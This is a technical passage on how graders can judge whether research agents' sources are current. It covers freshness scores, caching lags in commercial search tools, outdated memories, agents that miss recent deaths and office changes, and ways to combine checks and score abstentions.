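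Filtering on the dates printed in the pages would not have removed the NATO page. A grader can catch such a page by finding the most recent event that the page says has already happened. The grader needs to check the main text separately from sidebars, because otherwise a sidebar would make the 2016 missile article appear to date from 2023.

### A formula for freshness

Chen and colleagues also combine the ages of an engine's pages into one freshness score:

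- F = the average of 1 / (1 + age in days), over the pages that have a date.
- Adjusted F = F × (pages with a date / all pages).

The adjustment, which they call coverage, is meant to allow for engines whose pages are harder to date. For an engine that cites four pages, the calculation might look like this:

| Page | Age | 1 / (1 + age) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 days | 1 |
| B | 9 days | 0.1 |
| C | 99 days | 0.01 |
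| D | No date | Left out |

The three dated pages average 1.11 / 3, so F is 0.37. Three of the four pages have a date, so adjusted F is 0.37 × 0.75, or 0.28.

Page A contributes 90% of the score. If it were one day old instead of new, F would fall from 0.37 to 0.20. If page C were ten years old instead of 99 days old, F would still round to 0.37. The score is very sensitive to differences of a few hours in the age of new pages, but barely changes with differences of years in the age of old ones. One page from today and two from ten years ago score 0.33, the same as three two-day-old pages.

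This may explain why GPT-4o came first on the adjusted score in the electronics comparison, narrowly ahead of Claude, even though its median page was about 17 days older and the two had almost the same coverage. A few very new pages would be enough to put it ahead.

Multiplying by coverage is also a problem, because it gives the same result as including page D with a score of 0, the score an infinitely old page would get. An engine that cites a current but undated fares page therefore loses as much as one that cites a page from the 1990s.

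Errors in the dates can also produce impossible scores. If a page's stated publication time is 12 hours after the download, its age is −0.5 days and it scores 2, twice the supposed maximum. An age of exactly −1 day makes the formula divide by zero. Klimin's check shows that such dates occur, so anyone using the formula should remove negative ages first.

Reporting the median page age alongside the share of undated pages is clearer. A score for individual claims also needs an age limit that suits the claim, because a week-old page may be too old for a share price but fine for a founding date.

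### How old the agent's copy is

The time of a tool call doesn't show how old a stored copy was. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* measured this between 15 September and 10 November 2026 for ten consumer apps and the search services that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google sell to developers.

The researchers ran two websites of their own, so they could change the pages and see every request in the server logs. A typical test had four steps:

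1. They put up a new page containing several codes that nobody could guess.
2. They asked a service for one of the codes, which made it download the page.
3. They waited, and in some tests changed the page and its codes.
4. They asked the service for a different code from the same page.

If the service gave the second code without sending the server a new request, it must have kept a copy of the page, because that code had not been in its first answer. If it gave a code from the old version after the page had changed, its answer was out of date.

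OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all kept copies of web pages. OpenAI began giving updated answers about 30 minutes after a page changed, while Anthropic and xAI could still give outdated ones a day or more later. In a small test, Google downloaded the page again each time, but the researchers left it out of most of these experiments because its tool worked so unreliably on their sites.

The three services also shared copies between customers, so an agent can receive a copy that the service downloaded before the agent's run began, in response to another customer's question.

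#### Lags on public pages

The two test sites were new and unknown, and services may treat established websites differently, so the researchers also used eight public pages that each show a number that only rises, such as the count of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain. They asked each service for the current number every 45 minutes for about three days and recorded the real number every five minutes. If a service gave a number that had been correct eight hours earlier, its answer was eight hours behind. For Anthropic, they used the download time that its tool reports.

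| Service | Typical lag on public pages | Reports when it downloaded the page |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Near zero | No |
| OpenAI | About 1 hour | No |
| xAI | About 8 hours | No |
| Anthropic | About 11 hours | Yes |

The lags for xAI and Anthropic are about what you would expect if a service kept copies for a day, since a copy read at a random time would then be 12 hours old on average. When Google's tool failed to fetch a page, it sometimes gave an outdated number anyway, typically one more than a day old.

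The researchers also used Anthropic's reported times to examine the 90 busy homepages where they had found 20 stale answers. About 65% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than an hour old, and 7% from copies more than a week old. Copies that old could affect the ferry example. If the agent's tool had returned a copy of the timetable page saved before 15 September, the agent would have read the summer times even though the live page was correct. The tool would have caused the error, so a better model would have made the same mistake.

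Websites can limit the reuse of copies through a standard called Cache-Control, but the services mostly ignored it. OpenAI and xAI behaved the same under all 19 settings the researchers tried. In mid-October, Anthropic began to obey one of them, an instruction not to store the page, but its tool kept returning an old copy of the NIST beacon, which has the same instruction. Anthropic's change also means that measurements like these can become outdated within weeks.

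#### Old answers after a new download

An AI system can fetch the updated version of a page and still answer from the old one. OpenAI's system did this in about 60% of follow-up answers where the server log showed that it had just fetched the update. Anthropic's never did, and xAI's rarely did.

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* suggests that OpenAI's tool may answer from its saved copy of a page, then download a new copy for the next question. The outdated answers took less time and used about a third less input, as if the model had not read a new page. This would also help explain why the public pages lagged by about an hour, since the previous question had come 45 minutes earlier. But the researchers couldn't see inside the tool, so this is a guess.

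For a grader, this means that a website's own log is weak evidence of what the agent read.

Services can also cache failures. After the researchers repaired a broken page, Anthropic's service still reported it as broken up to 11 hours later. If an agent truthfully reports such an error, a grader who visits the page and finds it working may think the agent invented an excuse.

#### Finding the retrieval time

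Only Anthropic's service reports when it downloaded a page. That time matched the researchers' own records to within about a minute, and the service also returns the text it retrieved. Google reports only whether the fetch succeeded. OpenAI and xAI returned no fetch report in these tests, which reached them through an intermediary, OpenRouter. They returned citations, but a citation doesn't show that a fetch worked. xAI cited the page in nearly every answer, although 46% of those answers said that the page could not be read.

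Without a retrieval time, it is hard to tell an outdated answer from a wrong one. For the busy homepages, the researchers tried to identify stale answers by comparing each answer with their own copies of the page. They checked this method against the times Anthropic reported. Of the answers the method marked as stale, 76% were stale, but it missed half of all stale answers.

Developers can avoid some of the uncertainty by forcing a new download. The latest version of Anthropic's tool has a setting for this. Adding a random, unused parameter to the end of the web address also made OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's tools fetch the page again.

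### Dates the agent could not see

A grader's program may find a date that never reached the agent. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* placed codes in JSON-LD blocks and asked services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to report them. None ever did, although all three could read codes in the ordinary text of the same pages. The services probably remove JSON-LD blocks when they convert a page to plain text for the model.

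Klimin found 62% of his dates in JSON-LD. Some of those pages probably also showed the date in their visible text, but an agent using one of these services would have had no date for any that did not. The tests did not cover meta tags, which a conversion to plain text could also drop. xAI read only the first half megabyte of very long pages, so an agent using it would miss a "last updated" line at the bottom.

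The grader needs to extract dates twice, once from the original page and once from the text that the tool gave the agent. Suppose a summer timetable has an end date of 14 September in its JSON-LD block but not in its visible text, and the tool returned only the visible text. A grader who downloads the whole page can see that the timetable no longer applies on 1 October and should mark the source as stale. But the grader should not also mark the agent down for ignoring a warning, because the agent could not have read the end date.

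## Deciding whether a source is current enough

A fixed age limit, the simplest test of whether a source is current, rejects some good sources and accepts some outdated ones. A 1998 page that gives 1962 as the year the Gannet Island ferry began is still a good source, because a founding date doesn't change. A page published on 8 May 2026 that named Viktor Orbán as Hungary's prime minister was out of date the next day, when he left office. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) included his departure among the many recent changes in *BlindToChange*, a test of whether agents notice such events.

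An outdated claim can become true again. Orbán was prime minister from 1998 to 2002 and returned to office in 2010, so a page from 2001 that named him as prime minister was wrong in 2005 but right in 2015. The ferry's summer timetable may also apply again next year. A source's age makes it more likely that a fact has changed but doesn't show that it has, so a grader needs to know whether the fact was the same on the date the source describes and on the date the question asks about.

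### Age limits and later sources

A fixed limit, such as 30 days for every source, is easy to apply and leaves little room for disagreement. It works when all the facts change at a similar pace, as they might in a survey of ferry fares. When a question involves facts that change at different rates, the limit can reject an old history page that is still accurate and accept a week-old page about Orbán that is already out of date.

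A limit that depends on the kind of fact avoids some of these errors. If changes happen at random moments, a rough rule is:

- Age limit ≈ accepted risk × average time between changes.

With an accepted risk of 2% and invented intervals, the limits would be:

| Fact | Average time between changes | Age limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adult ferry fare | 1 year | 7 days |
| Name of the mayor | 6 years | 44 days |
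| Year the service began | Never changes | None |

A source's age should be counted from when someone last confirmed the fact, which may be long before the page was last modified. Comparing that age with how often the fact usually changes doesn't work when a change has a fixed date. A summer timetable published on 14 September is only two days old on 16 September, but it is already out of date if the winter timetable has started. The usual time between changes can also vary. For example, a mayor's name needs a fresher source in the week after an election than in the middle of a term.

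The most direct test is to search for a later source that supersedes the first. This can reveal a change that came sooner than expected, or show that an old page is still right. The query should not contain the answer being checked. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) search for "current inflation rate" instead of "inflation dropped to 2%" because the neutral wording is more likely to find evidence against the claim.

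A later source supersedes an earlier one only if both describe the same fact. Ben Avraham and colleagues cite a 2019 study as one example of outdated information. It found that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involved illegal activity, and they contrast this with a figure of less than 1% for the illicit share of all cryptocurrency transaction volume. The first figure is a share of the number of bitcoin transactions, and the second is a share of the value of transactions in all cryptocurrencies, so the newer figure alone doesn't show that the older one is out of date.

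Finding no later source is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. In one of Phukan and colleagues' examples, an agent checked whether Ed Iskenderian, a maker of racing-car parts, was still alive. All five results were about his 103rd and 104th birthdays, and the agent recommended him as a guest curator. He had died on 4 February 2026. The newest dated result named in the example was from September 2025, so the agent could conclude only that he had been alive then.

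Searching for a later source takes extra work for every claim, so a grader can decide which claims need a search based on the kind of fact each one states. The grader can then use the search results to decide whether the source is current. If nothing newer turns up, the grader should record the date of the latest confirmation instead of marking the source as current.

### When the agent has both versions

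An agent may retrieve the later source and still answer from the earlier one. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) studied how this happens in agents' memories, the notes that an agent stores and searches later. Suppose an agent has stored "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, later, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Both match the question "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?" about equally well, because the question names the cyclist but neither team.

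Murshed built the test from 892 facts in the public database Wikidata that had changed between 2010 and 2020, and reported results on 468 of them. A search that ranked memories by similarity of meaning put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions, and a keyword search did so for 59%.

A simple fix is to take the two best matches and put the one with the later timestamp first. This raised the share of questions with the current version in first place from 46% to 93%. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, the share was only 53%, because the newest version was often not among the two best matches. The fix also depends on accurate timestamps. When Murshed shuffled them, the overall share fell to 48%, about the same as with no fix.

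Putting the current version first did not always improve the answers. Murshed gave the top five results to two language models and asked them to answer. The table shows how one of them, Qwen2.5 14B, performed under four policies for storing and ranking memories. In the last two policies, the system identifies the subject of the question and ranks what it has stored about the fact being asked for, newest first.

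| Policy | Current version first | Correct answers, no dates shown | Correct answers, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Similarity, then timestamp | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| Subject matching, old versions kept | 98.9% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| Subject matching, old versions overwritten | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

Sorting by timestamp doubled the retrieval score but reduced Qwen's share of correct answers from 56% to 33%. The order of the results seems to be part of the reason, as Qwen apparently tended to follow the last version it read. When Murshed reversed the order of the same five results, sorting by timestamp beat similarity alone by 13.9 percentage points. The other model, GLM-4.6, did somewhat better with timestamp sorting than without it.

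The last two policies give a cleaner comparison because they returned the same first result for every question. They therefore score equally on any metric based only on the first result. The policy that keeps old versions scores higher when the metric is whether the current version appears anywhere in the top five, because that policy never loses the current version. Yet without dates, Qwen answered correctly three times as often when the system had overwritten the old versions. GLM-4.6 answered correctly 98% of the time when old versions were overwritten and 68% when they were kept.

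Murshed proposes a metric called contamination, the share of questions for which the top results contain both a current and an outdated version. In 42 comparisons between policies, the usual metric favored the one with lower model accuracy 13 times, while contamination did so twice. But contamination is also zero when every result is outdated, so a grader has to also report the share of questions for which the current version was retrieved.

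Showing the year beside each memory removed nearly all of the difference. For a web agent, it is therefore important to know whether the model received the date along with the text, which the page-fetching tools described earlier don't guarantee. These effects may be larger or smaller in web search, because the memories were single sentences written from templates and Murshed tested only two models as readers.

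Overwriting also works only if the system recognises that two statements describe the same fact. A policy that matched exact names put the current version first for 97% of questions when every statement used the subject's full name. When later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for the Mexican politician Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 17%. A grading program that searches for superseding pages by exact name would probably miss many of them for the same reason.

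### Changes the agent never looks for

In Murshed's test, the question names the fact that has changed. People often ask for something broader and leave the agent to work out which facts matter. For example, when Phukan and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the Bayeux Tapestry Museum would be open, it found that the museum is closed until October 2027. But when they asked for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, it recommended the museum as an afternoon stop without checking whether it would be open.

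*BlindToChange* measures this difference with pairs of questions about the same recent event. One pair concerns Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who died on 5 March 2026:

- The direct question asks whether Tony Hoare is alive.
- The indirect question asks which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword for a book on the history of programming languages.

The direct question tests whether the agent can find the change, and the indirect one tests whether it looks for it without being asked. An agent passes the indirect question if it doesn't recommend the person for something they can no longer do. It may still mention Hoare's past work.

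An agent could also pass by chance, simply by naming other people. To make this unlikely, the researchers selected the questions separately for each model:

1. They took 2,078 deaths and 751 ended terms of office from Wikidata, all dated between February and June 2026. These events came after the latest training cutoff that any of the models' developers had reported.
2. An LLM wrote five indirect questions for each event.
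3. Each model answered every indirect question three times without search. The researchers kept a question for that model only if all three answers recommended the person.
4. They sampled up to 200 of the remaining questions about deaths and 200 about terms of office, with no more than one per event, and asked them again with search turned on.

They tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort, which sets how much a model reasons before it answers. Six of the models had a search tool from their own provider. For those six, the median gaps between the direct and indirect scores were:

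| Event | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 40.5 points | 27.5 points |
| End of a term of office | 18.7 points | 15.0 points |

The results for deaths vary widely between models:

| Model | Direct, high effort | Indirect, high effort | Gap, high effort | Gap, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 92.0% | 8.0 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 87.5% | 12.5 | 45.5 |
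| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0% | 72.5% | 27.5 | −9.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% | 51.5 | 52.5 |

At low effort, Qwen answered only 21% of the direct questions and 30% of the indirect ones correctly, so its negative gap is not a good result. A small gap means little unless the direct score is high.

#### Why the agents failed

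To find the cause of the failures, Phukan and colleagues also ran all eight models with one common search tool that logged every query and result. The instructions gave the date and told the model to search whenever a fact might have changed. The researchers then had an LLM sort the failures into four groups:

| What happened | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent retrieved the change but ignored it. | GLM-5.1 retrieved an article about the death of the quarterback Craig Morton and still recommended him to help with a museum exhibit. |
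| It looked for the change but didn't find it. | DeepSeek V4 Pro searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025", although it was already 2026. |
| It made a related search that might have revealed the change. | DeepSeek V4 Pro checked whether the film-maker Alexander Kluge was "still active" and found that his production company was. |
| It made no search that could have revealed the change. | Qwen3.7-Max searched for David Hockney's iPad landscapes, but not for whether he was alive. |

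On deaths, the last group made up at least 75% of the failures in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort the researchers analysed. On terms of office, the failures were more evenly spread, and the two groups in which the agent never explicitly checked accounted for a median of half of them.

Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy depended heavily on whether it searched. With the common tool at low effort, it made no search for 68% of the indirect questions about deaths, and it got only 26.5% of them right. When it made at least two searches, it was right 79% of the time. Higher effort helped most models mainly because they checked more often. On questions about deaths, failures with no relevant search fell by an average of 28.9 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 28.1.

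Phukan and colleagues suggest that agents check office-holders more readily because people expect office-holders to change. If so, the agents already use a rough version of the limit based on how fast facts change, and it leads them to overlook deaths.

These scores don't show how often agents recommend dead people in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions on which each model's memory was sure to mislead it. Asking whether someone is alive also hints that they may not be, which makes the direct question easier. An agent might sometimes pass an indirect question without learning of the death, because its search turned up other names. This probably isn't the main explanation, since most accepted answers mentioned the person, usually with a note about the change.

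### Grading a missing check

The Hockney case shows that a run can contain only current sources and still fail to check a fact its answer depends on. Someone asked for established British artists who could make a new digital landscape. Qwen recommended Hockney and retrieved pages about his iPad drawings, including coverage of a sale in October 2025. Those pages still describe his work accurately, and a claim that he drew landscapes on an iPad could pass all four checks on fetching, support, use and currency. But the answer also depended on the unstated assumption that he was alive, and he had died on 11 June 2026.

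A grader can look for such gaps by listing what must be true for the answer to be useful, whether or not the answer states it. For Hockney, the list would include that he is alive and accepts commissions. For each item, the grader then searches the log for a query or page that could have revealed a change. There are three possible results:

- **Confirmed:** a source shows that the assumption held at the relevant date.
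- **Checked but not confirmed:** the agent looked, but the evidence was missing or too old. Iskenderian belongs here.
- **Not checked:** the agent never looked. Hockney belongs here.

An unchecked assumption may still be true. If Hockney had been alive, the same run would have led to a good recommendation, but only by luck. The grader should therefore record whether the agent checked the assumption and, separately, whether it was true.

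An agent can't check everything, and each candidate who fails a check has to be replaced by another who also needs checking. Phukan and colleagues recommend weighing how likely an assumption is to be outdated against how much the answer depends on it. A recommended person is unlikely to have died in any particular month, but if they have, the whole recommendation is useless. A museum's café prices may change more often, but an outdated price would rarely ruin a trip.

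Some changes would be hard to catch even with such a list. In another of their examples, a drought drives the animals away from a safari reserve. An agent that confirms the reserve is open may still recommend it, although visitors now see few animals. A grader using the same list of obvious assumptions would also miss the problem.

### Keeping the grader up to date

A grader also needs current facts, and an answer key can become as outdated as a web page. The earlier solution was to update the key by hand. *FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that includes fast-changing facts and questions with false premises, and its creators promised to update the answers regularly. According to Phukan and colleagues, the FreshQA team rechecks the answers every week. That is about 31,000 checks a year, and an answer can still go out of date between updates.

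Some later question sets reduce the work of updating answers by taking them from a source that records its own changes. PAT-Questions, for example, reruns a Wikidata query to refresh each answer. This works well for office-holders and sports teams, but most of what agents write about isn't in a database.

*DREAM* instead gives the grader search tools. Before grading a research report, an agent searches for the essential facts on the topic and turns each one into a yes/no question. An LLM then answers those questions from the report, and the score is the share of facts the report covers.

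In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham and colleagues argue that graders without search tools can't judge whether a report is up to date. To test their approach, they had a research agent write three reports on each of 20 fast-changing topics. One report used information available in December 2025, one used only information from before January 2025, and one used only information from before January 2024. They compared *DREAM*'s checklist with two scores from an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, whose criteria come from an LLM without search tools.

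| Information available up to | *DREAM* checklist | DeepResearch Bench: comprehensiveness | DeepResearch Bench: insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 79.4 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| January 2025 | 44.8 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| January 2024 | 22.3 | 44.8 | 41.7 |

The questions about TikTok show why the scores differ. The law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business by a deadline that President Trump had extended several times. DeepResearch Bench grades a report on whether it gives the initial deadline and explains possible extensions, which a year-old report could do. *DREAM* grades a report on whether it gives 23 January 2026 as the current deadline.

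On two of the 20 topics, protein structure prediction and the supply of weight-loss drugs, the checklist scored the report limited to information from before January 2025 higher than the current one. The overall pattern is still clear, and the real effect of outdated information may be larger than measured. The researchers limited the older reports partly by filtering search results by date, and El Lahib and colleagues found that date filters let through a good deal of later information.

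The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one Ben Avraham and colleagues draw. It suggests that a grader needs access to current facts but doesn't have to search for them itself. The LLM that applied the checklist had no search tools, and it could tell that a report was outdated because an agent had already looked up the current facts. The *BlindToChange* judge also received the relevant facts, in this case a death or end of office, with each answer. It agreed with a human on at least 98.5% of its labels.

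Sometimes the run contains enough information for the grader to decide whether a source is current. If the agent fetched a timetable that is valid until 14 September and the question is about 1 October, an LLM grader can tell without searching that the timetable doesn't cover that date. The grader needs search tools when the newer fact isn't in the run, the answer key or the grader's training data.

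The experiment also changes two things at once, since *DREAM*'s questions are both more specific and more current. Grading the same reports with an equally specific checklist written without search would show how much of the difference comes from searching. Ben Avraham and colleagues compared checklists made with and without retrieval, but only by asking people to rate the questions. Ratings of how easy the questions were to verify rose from 0.75 to 0.91 when the agent could search.

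The checklist also doesn't distinguish missing facts from outdated ones. A report that omits the TikTok deadline and one that gives an old deadline both fail the same question, although the second would mislead readers more. *DREAM* computes a separate factuality score by extracting claims from the report and searching for evidence for and against each one, which is closer to searching for a superseding source. The researchers tested this score on 15 pairs of true and false claims, with a supporting web page for every claim. The score fell as they replaced true claims with false ones, while the result of checking citations alone barely changed. Most of the false claims were myths or fringe views rather than outdated facts, so the test is only indirect evidence that the score can detect outdated claims.

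A grader that searches may also overlook the same things as the agent. For the Hockney question, it might build a checklist about British artists and iPads that omits whether each artist is alive. Neither study tests whether this happens.

### Questions about the past

The newest source can be the wrong one for a question about the past. Asked when the last ferry left on 1 September, an agent that always prefers the newest page would use the winter timetable and answer 18:00 instead of 19:30.

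The grader should compare the date in the question with the period that the source covers:

- A source fits the question if the start of its period ≤ the date asked about < the end of its period.

The summer timetable ends on 15 September, so it works for a question about 1 September but not one about 1 October. A source that gives a full history can work for both. A Wikipedia article that lists Orbán's two periods in office is a good source for questions about 2005, 2015 and June 2026, as long as the agent reads the years.

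Publication date matters in a different way when someone has corrected the record. In an invented example, the ferry operator reports 12,000 passengers for August and later corrects the figure to 11,400. The right source then depends on the question:

| Question | Right figure |
|---|---|
| How many passengers travelled in August? | The corrected figure, 11,400 |
| What figure did the operator first report? | The original figure, 12,000 |

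Both questions are about August, but only the second needs the older source. Forecasting tests are like the second question, so an agent that uses the corrected figure in one is using information that was not yet available on the forecast date.

A system that overwrites old facts in its memory can't answer questions about them later. Overwriting gave the best results in Murshed's test, but every question there asked for the current value. Murshed warns against it where the history matters, as in audits and legal compliance. A system can instead keep the old statement and mark it as no longer valid. When the system could reliably match statements about the same fact, this method put the current version first as often as overwriting did, but it used about twice as much storage.

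The search tool also has to use the marks that show which facts are superseded. Murshed found that the default search in Graphiti, a memory system that adds these marks, doesn't use them. On 150 facts, it put the current version first only 35% of the time, compared with 83% when Murshed ranked valid facts above superseded ones.

The order in which facts arrive can also mislead a system. In another test, Murshed delivered the older of two versions last for a quarter of the facts. A system that kept whatever arrived most recently put the current version first for 73% of questions, down from 97%. Contamination stayed at zero because the system had replaced the current fact with the outdated one, leaving no contradiction. A system that overwrote a fact only when the new statement had a later timestamp stayed at 97%. A web agent faces the same risk if it treats the last page it opened as the most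 recent.

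## Combining the checks into one score

The four checks in the ferry example had pass rates of 80%, 80%, 60% and 80%. They average 75%, although only one claim in five passed every check. Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of the agent.

### Averages, gates and joint pass rates

A grader can average the checks, require each claim to pass all of them, or use some of them as gates, which a claim must pass before it earns credit for any other check. In the table, fetching and support are gates. A claim that passes both can earn half its marks for use and half for currency.

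| Claim | Average of the checks | Fetching and support as gates | All four required |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1. Fare | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C2. Last boat | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| C3. Crossing time | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| C4. Bicycles | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| C5. First year of service | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Whole answer | 75% | 40% | 20% |

Averaging gives the bicycle claim 75% because the agent fetched a current page and used it, although the page contradicts the claim. The gates remove that credit. Which checks should be gates depends on the reader. A passenger would also want currency to be a gate, because relying on C2 could leave them stranded on the island, while C5 would do them no harm.

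The separate pass rates don't determine what share of the claims pass every check. With these four rates, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, depending on how many of the failures fall on the same claims.

The two kinds of score can also rank agents differently. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 40 small research projects, each with a list of required steps. Asta Panda completed 70.5% of the steps on average but finished no projects, while Asta CodeScientist completed 65.3% of the steps and finished two projects (5%). A difference of two projects is weak evidence that CodeScientist is better. One would expect low completion rates, because an agent that succeeds at each of ten steps 70% of the time will finish only about 3% of projects.

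Each figure suits a different purpose:

- **The joint pass rate (20%)** is the one to publish when readers will act on claims without checking them. It needs an explanation, because three of the five ferry claims are true.
- **A gated score (40%)** suits a comparison in which some failures matter more than others. The grader should name the gates and choose them before seeing the results.
- **The four separate rates** show a developer what to fix. Their average (75%) can track progress between versions of one agent, especially when so few claims pass everything that the joint rate barely moves.

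The joint rate also accumulates the grader's own errors. If each of four checks wrongly fails 5% of good claims, and the errors are independent, a flawless agent would score only 81%.

### How TRACE weighs evidence against efficiency

*TRACE* combines accuracy, evidence and efficiency into a single score for a run, which Chen and colleagues call trajectory utility. With the weights they used, the main formulas are:

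- Utility = correctness × √efficiency × √cognitive quality.
- Efficiency = (1 + 0.05 × ln(number of actions)) / (1 + ln(total cost)).
- Cognitive quality = (grounding + robustness) / 2.

Correctness is 1 or 0, so it acts as a gate. The total cost adds up the agent's actions, and a small bonus for the number of actions compensates for harder tasks. Robustness measures how quickly the agent recovers from misleading information that the researchers planted.

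To score grounding, *TRACE* uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that the cited evidence supports each claim, then takes the geometric mean of those probabilities. A single low value pulls this mean down sharply. If the model gave four of the ferry claims a probability of 0.99 and the bicycle claim 0.01, grounding would be 0.39, compared with an ordinary average of 0.79.

Chen and colleagues also use a geometric mean for the overall score, on the principle that research is only as strong as its weakest part. But they first take the arithmetic mean of grounding and robustness, which undoes much of the effect. A correct answer with a grounding of 0 but perfect efficiency and robustness still scores √0.5, or 0.71, the same as a fully grounded answer with half the efficiency. If grounding were a separate factor in the product, the ungrounded answer would score 0.

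The table shows seven of the nine agents tested on *TRACE*'s main question set. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly on the first attempt.

| Agent | Accuracy | Utility | Efficiency | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.2% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 75.4% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8% | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| WebSailor-V2 | 62.5% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
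| AgentFounder | 60.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| ReSum-GRPO | 58.8% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.2% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Ranking by utility puts Gemini ahead of OpenAI and drops DeepSeek from third place to sixth. DeepSeek's low efficiency explains most of its fall, since its grounding is slightly better than ReSum-GRPO's, which overtakes it. The utility ranking would therefore mislead someone who cares about evidence but not about efficiency.

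The utilities are also higher than the formula should produce. A wrong answer scores 0, so an agent's average over all questions should not exceed its accuracy unless its efficiency is often above 1. OpenAI's agent has an accuracy of 78.2% but a utility of 0.85. Chen and colleagues may have averaged over correct answers only, in which case accuracy does not directly affect the ranking. Multiplying each agent's utility by its accuracy would then give the average over all questions. With this adjustment, OpenAI and Gemini are almost level at 0.66, as are WebSailor-V2 and AgentFounder at 0.49.

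*TRACE* has no term for source dates, and its efficiency term discourages agents from checking them. An action counts as informative only if it returns text closer to the reference answer than anything the agent has already seen. A search that confirms an old fare page is still correct usually wouldn't count. The penalty for a second uninformative action in a row is up to 50% higher. The paper doesn't give the base penalty for an action, but if it is 1, an agent that found its answer in five actions and then made two confirming searches, both returning the same text, would lose about 6% of its utility.

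### Separate grades for evidence and freshness

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) proposes a memory for coding agents in which strong evidence can't make up for age. Each stored fact has an evidence grade (unknown, partial or proven) and a freshness grade (fresh or stale). Anything a language model proposes starts at partial or lower and becomes proven only after a program extracts it from the source or someone observes it directly.

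Two rules then apply to any answer that the agent derives from several facts:

1. The answer gets the weakest evidence grade among those facts.
2. If any of the facts is stale, the system refuses to answer and names the source that needs checking again.

Suppose the ferry agent adds the 40-minute crossing to the last boat's 19:30 departure and concludes that a passenger will reach Port Ellery at 20:10. If the departure time is graded proven and the crossing time only partial, the arrival time is partial. But the departure time is also stale, so the system would refuse and ask for the current timetable. Averaging the grades could have hidden the problem.

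Hsu and colleagues tested the refusal rule but not the weakest-grade rule, because every fact in their experiment was proven. They gave agents generated programs with 96 behaviours each, then delivered a changed version of the reference code. The agents had to label each behaviour as unaffected or affected, or as unprovable if the new content needed to decide was missing.

In seven such programs, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the affected and unprovable behaviours with a median F1 of 1.0 when it had *EA-Graph*'s memory. Its median was 0.27 with written notes and 0.29 with no notes. The larger Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.97 or higher in all three conditions, apparently because it could usually reconstruct the missing information itself. Each model ran only once per program in each condition.

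Checking for changes in large units can flag many claims that are still valid. Checking whole files would have flagged about 88 of the 96 behaviours, although a change had affected only about 17. An agent that refused to answer about any flagged behaviour would answer 8 questions instead of 79. A web agent would make the same mistake if it treated every claim from a page as stale because someone corrected a phone number on it. *EA-Graph* avoids this by keeping a hash of the passage or value behind each claim.

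### When refusing is useful

Even with accurate checks, refusing whenever any fact is stale can make an agent much less useful. If each fact has a 5% chance of being stale, the agent will withhold about 40% of answers that depend on ten facts, including some that would have been right.

A refusal should usually lead a web agent to search again, because fetching a current page is often easy. If that fails, the agent can give the old fact with its date: "The last boat left at 19:30 under the summer timetable, which has ended." Hsu and colleagues similarly let an agent keep the last verified version of some code without claiming that it is still correct. A complete refusal makes more sense when a wrong answer could cause serious harm, as with the dose of a medicine.

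A score can also count a proper refusal as a mistake. Hsu and colleagues first measured repairs by the net change in the number of tests each program passed. When an agent disabled a behaviour it could no longer verify, tests that had passed began to fail, and the score fell. All but one of the apparent losses were refusals of this kind. Hsu's team then counted repairs, damage and refusals separately.

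### Scoring abstentions

If wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, an agent should always guess. *TIAR* (2026) describes a common alternative, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Answering then pays whenever the agent is more than 50% sure. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses a more general rule, in which the tester chooses a threshold t:

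- Score = (correct answers − wrong answers × t / (1 − t)) / all questions.

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is worthwhile only if the agent is at least 75% sure. An agent that abstains every time scores 0.

The rule also shows how a page's age should affect an answer. Suppose a fare changes at random, once a year on average, and the page's age is the only source of doubt. The chance that the fare is unchanged falls below 75% after about 105 days, so an agent with an older page should look again or abstain.

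For the ferry answer, a grader could give 1 point for a claim that passes every check, −3 for a false or outdated one, and 0 for one that is true but badly sourced. The original answer would score −5, because C2 and C4 are wrong. An agent that gave only the fare and declined the other four questions would score 1, and one that declined everything would score 0. An agent that answered all five properly would score 5.

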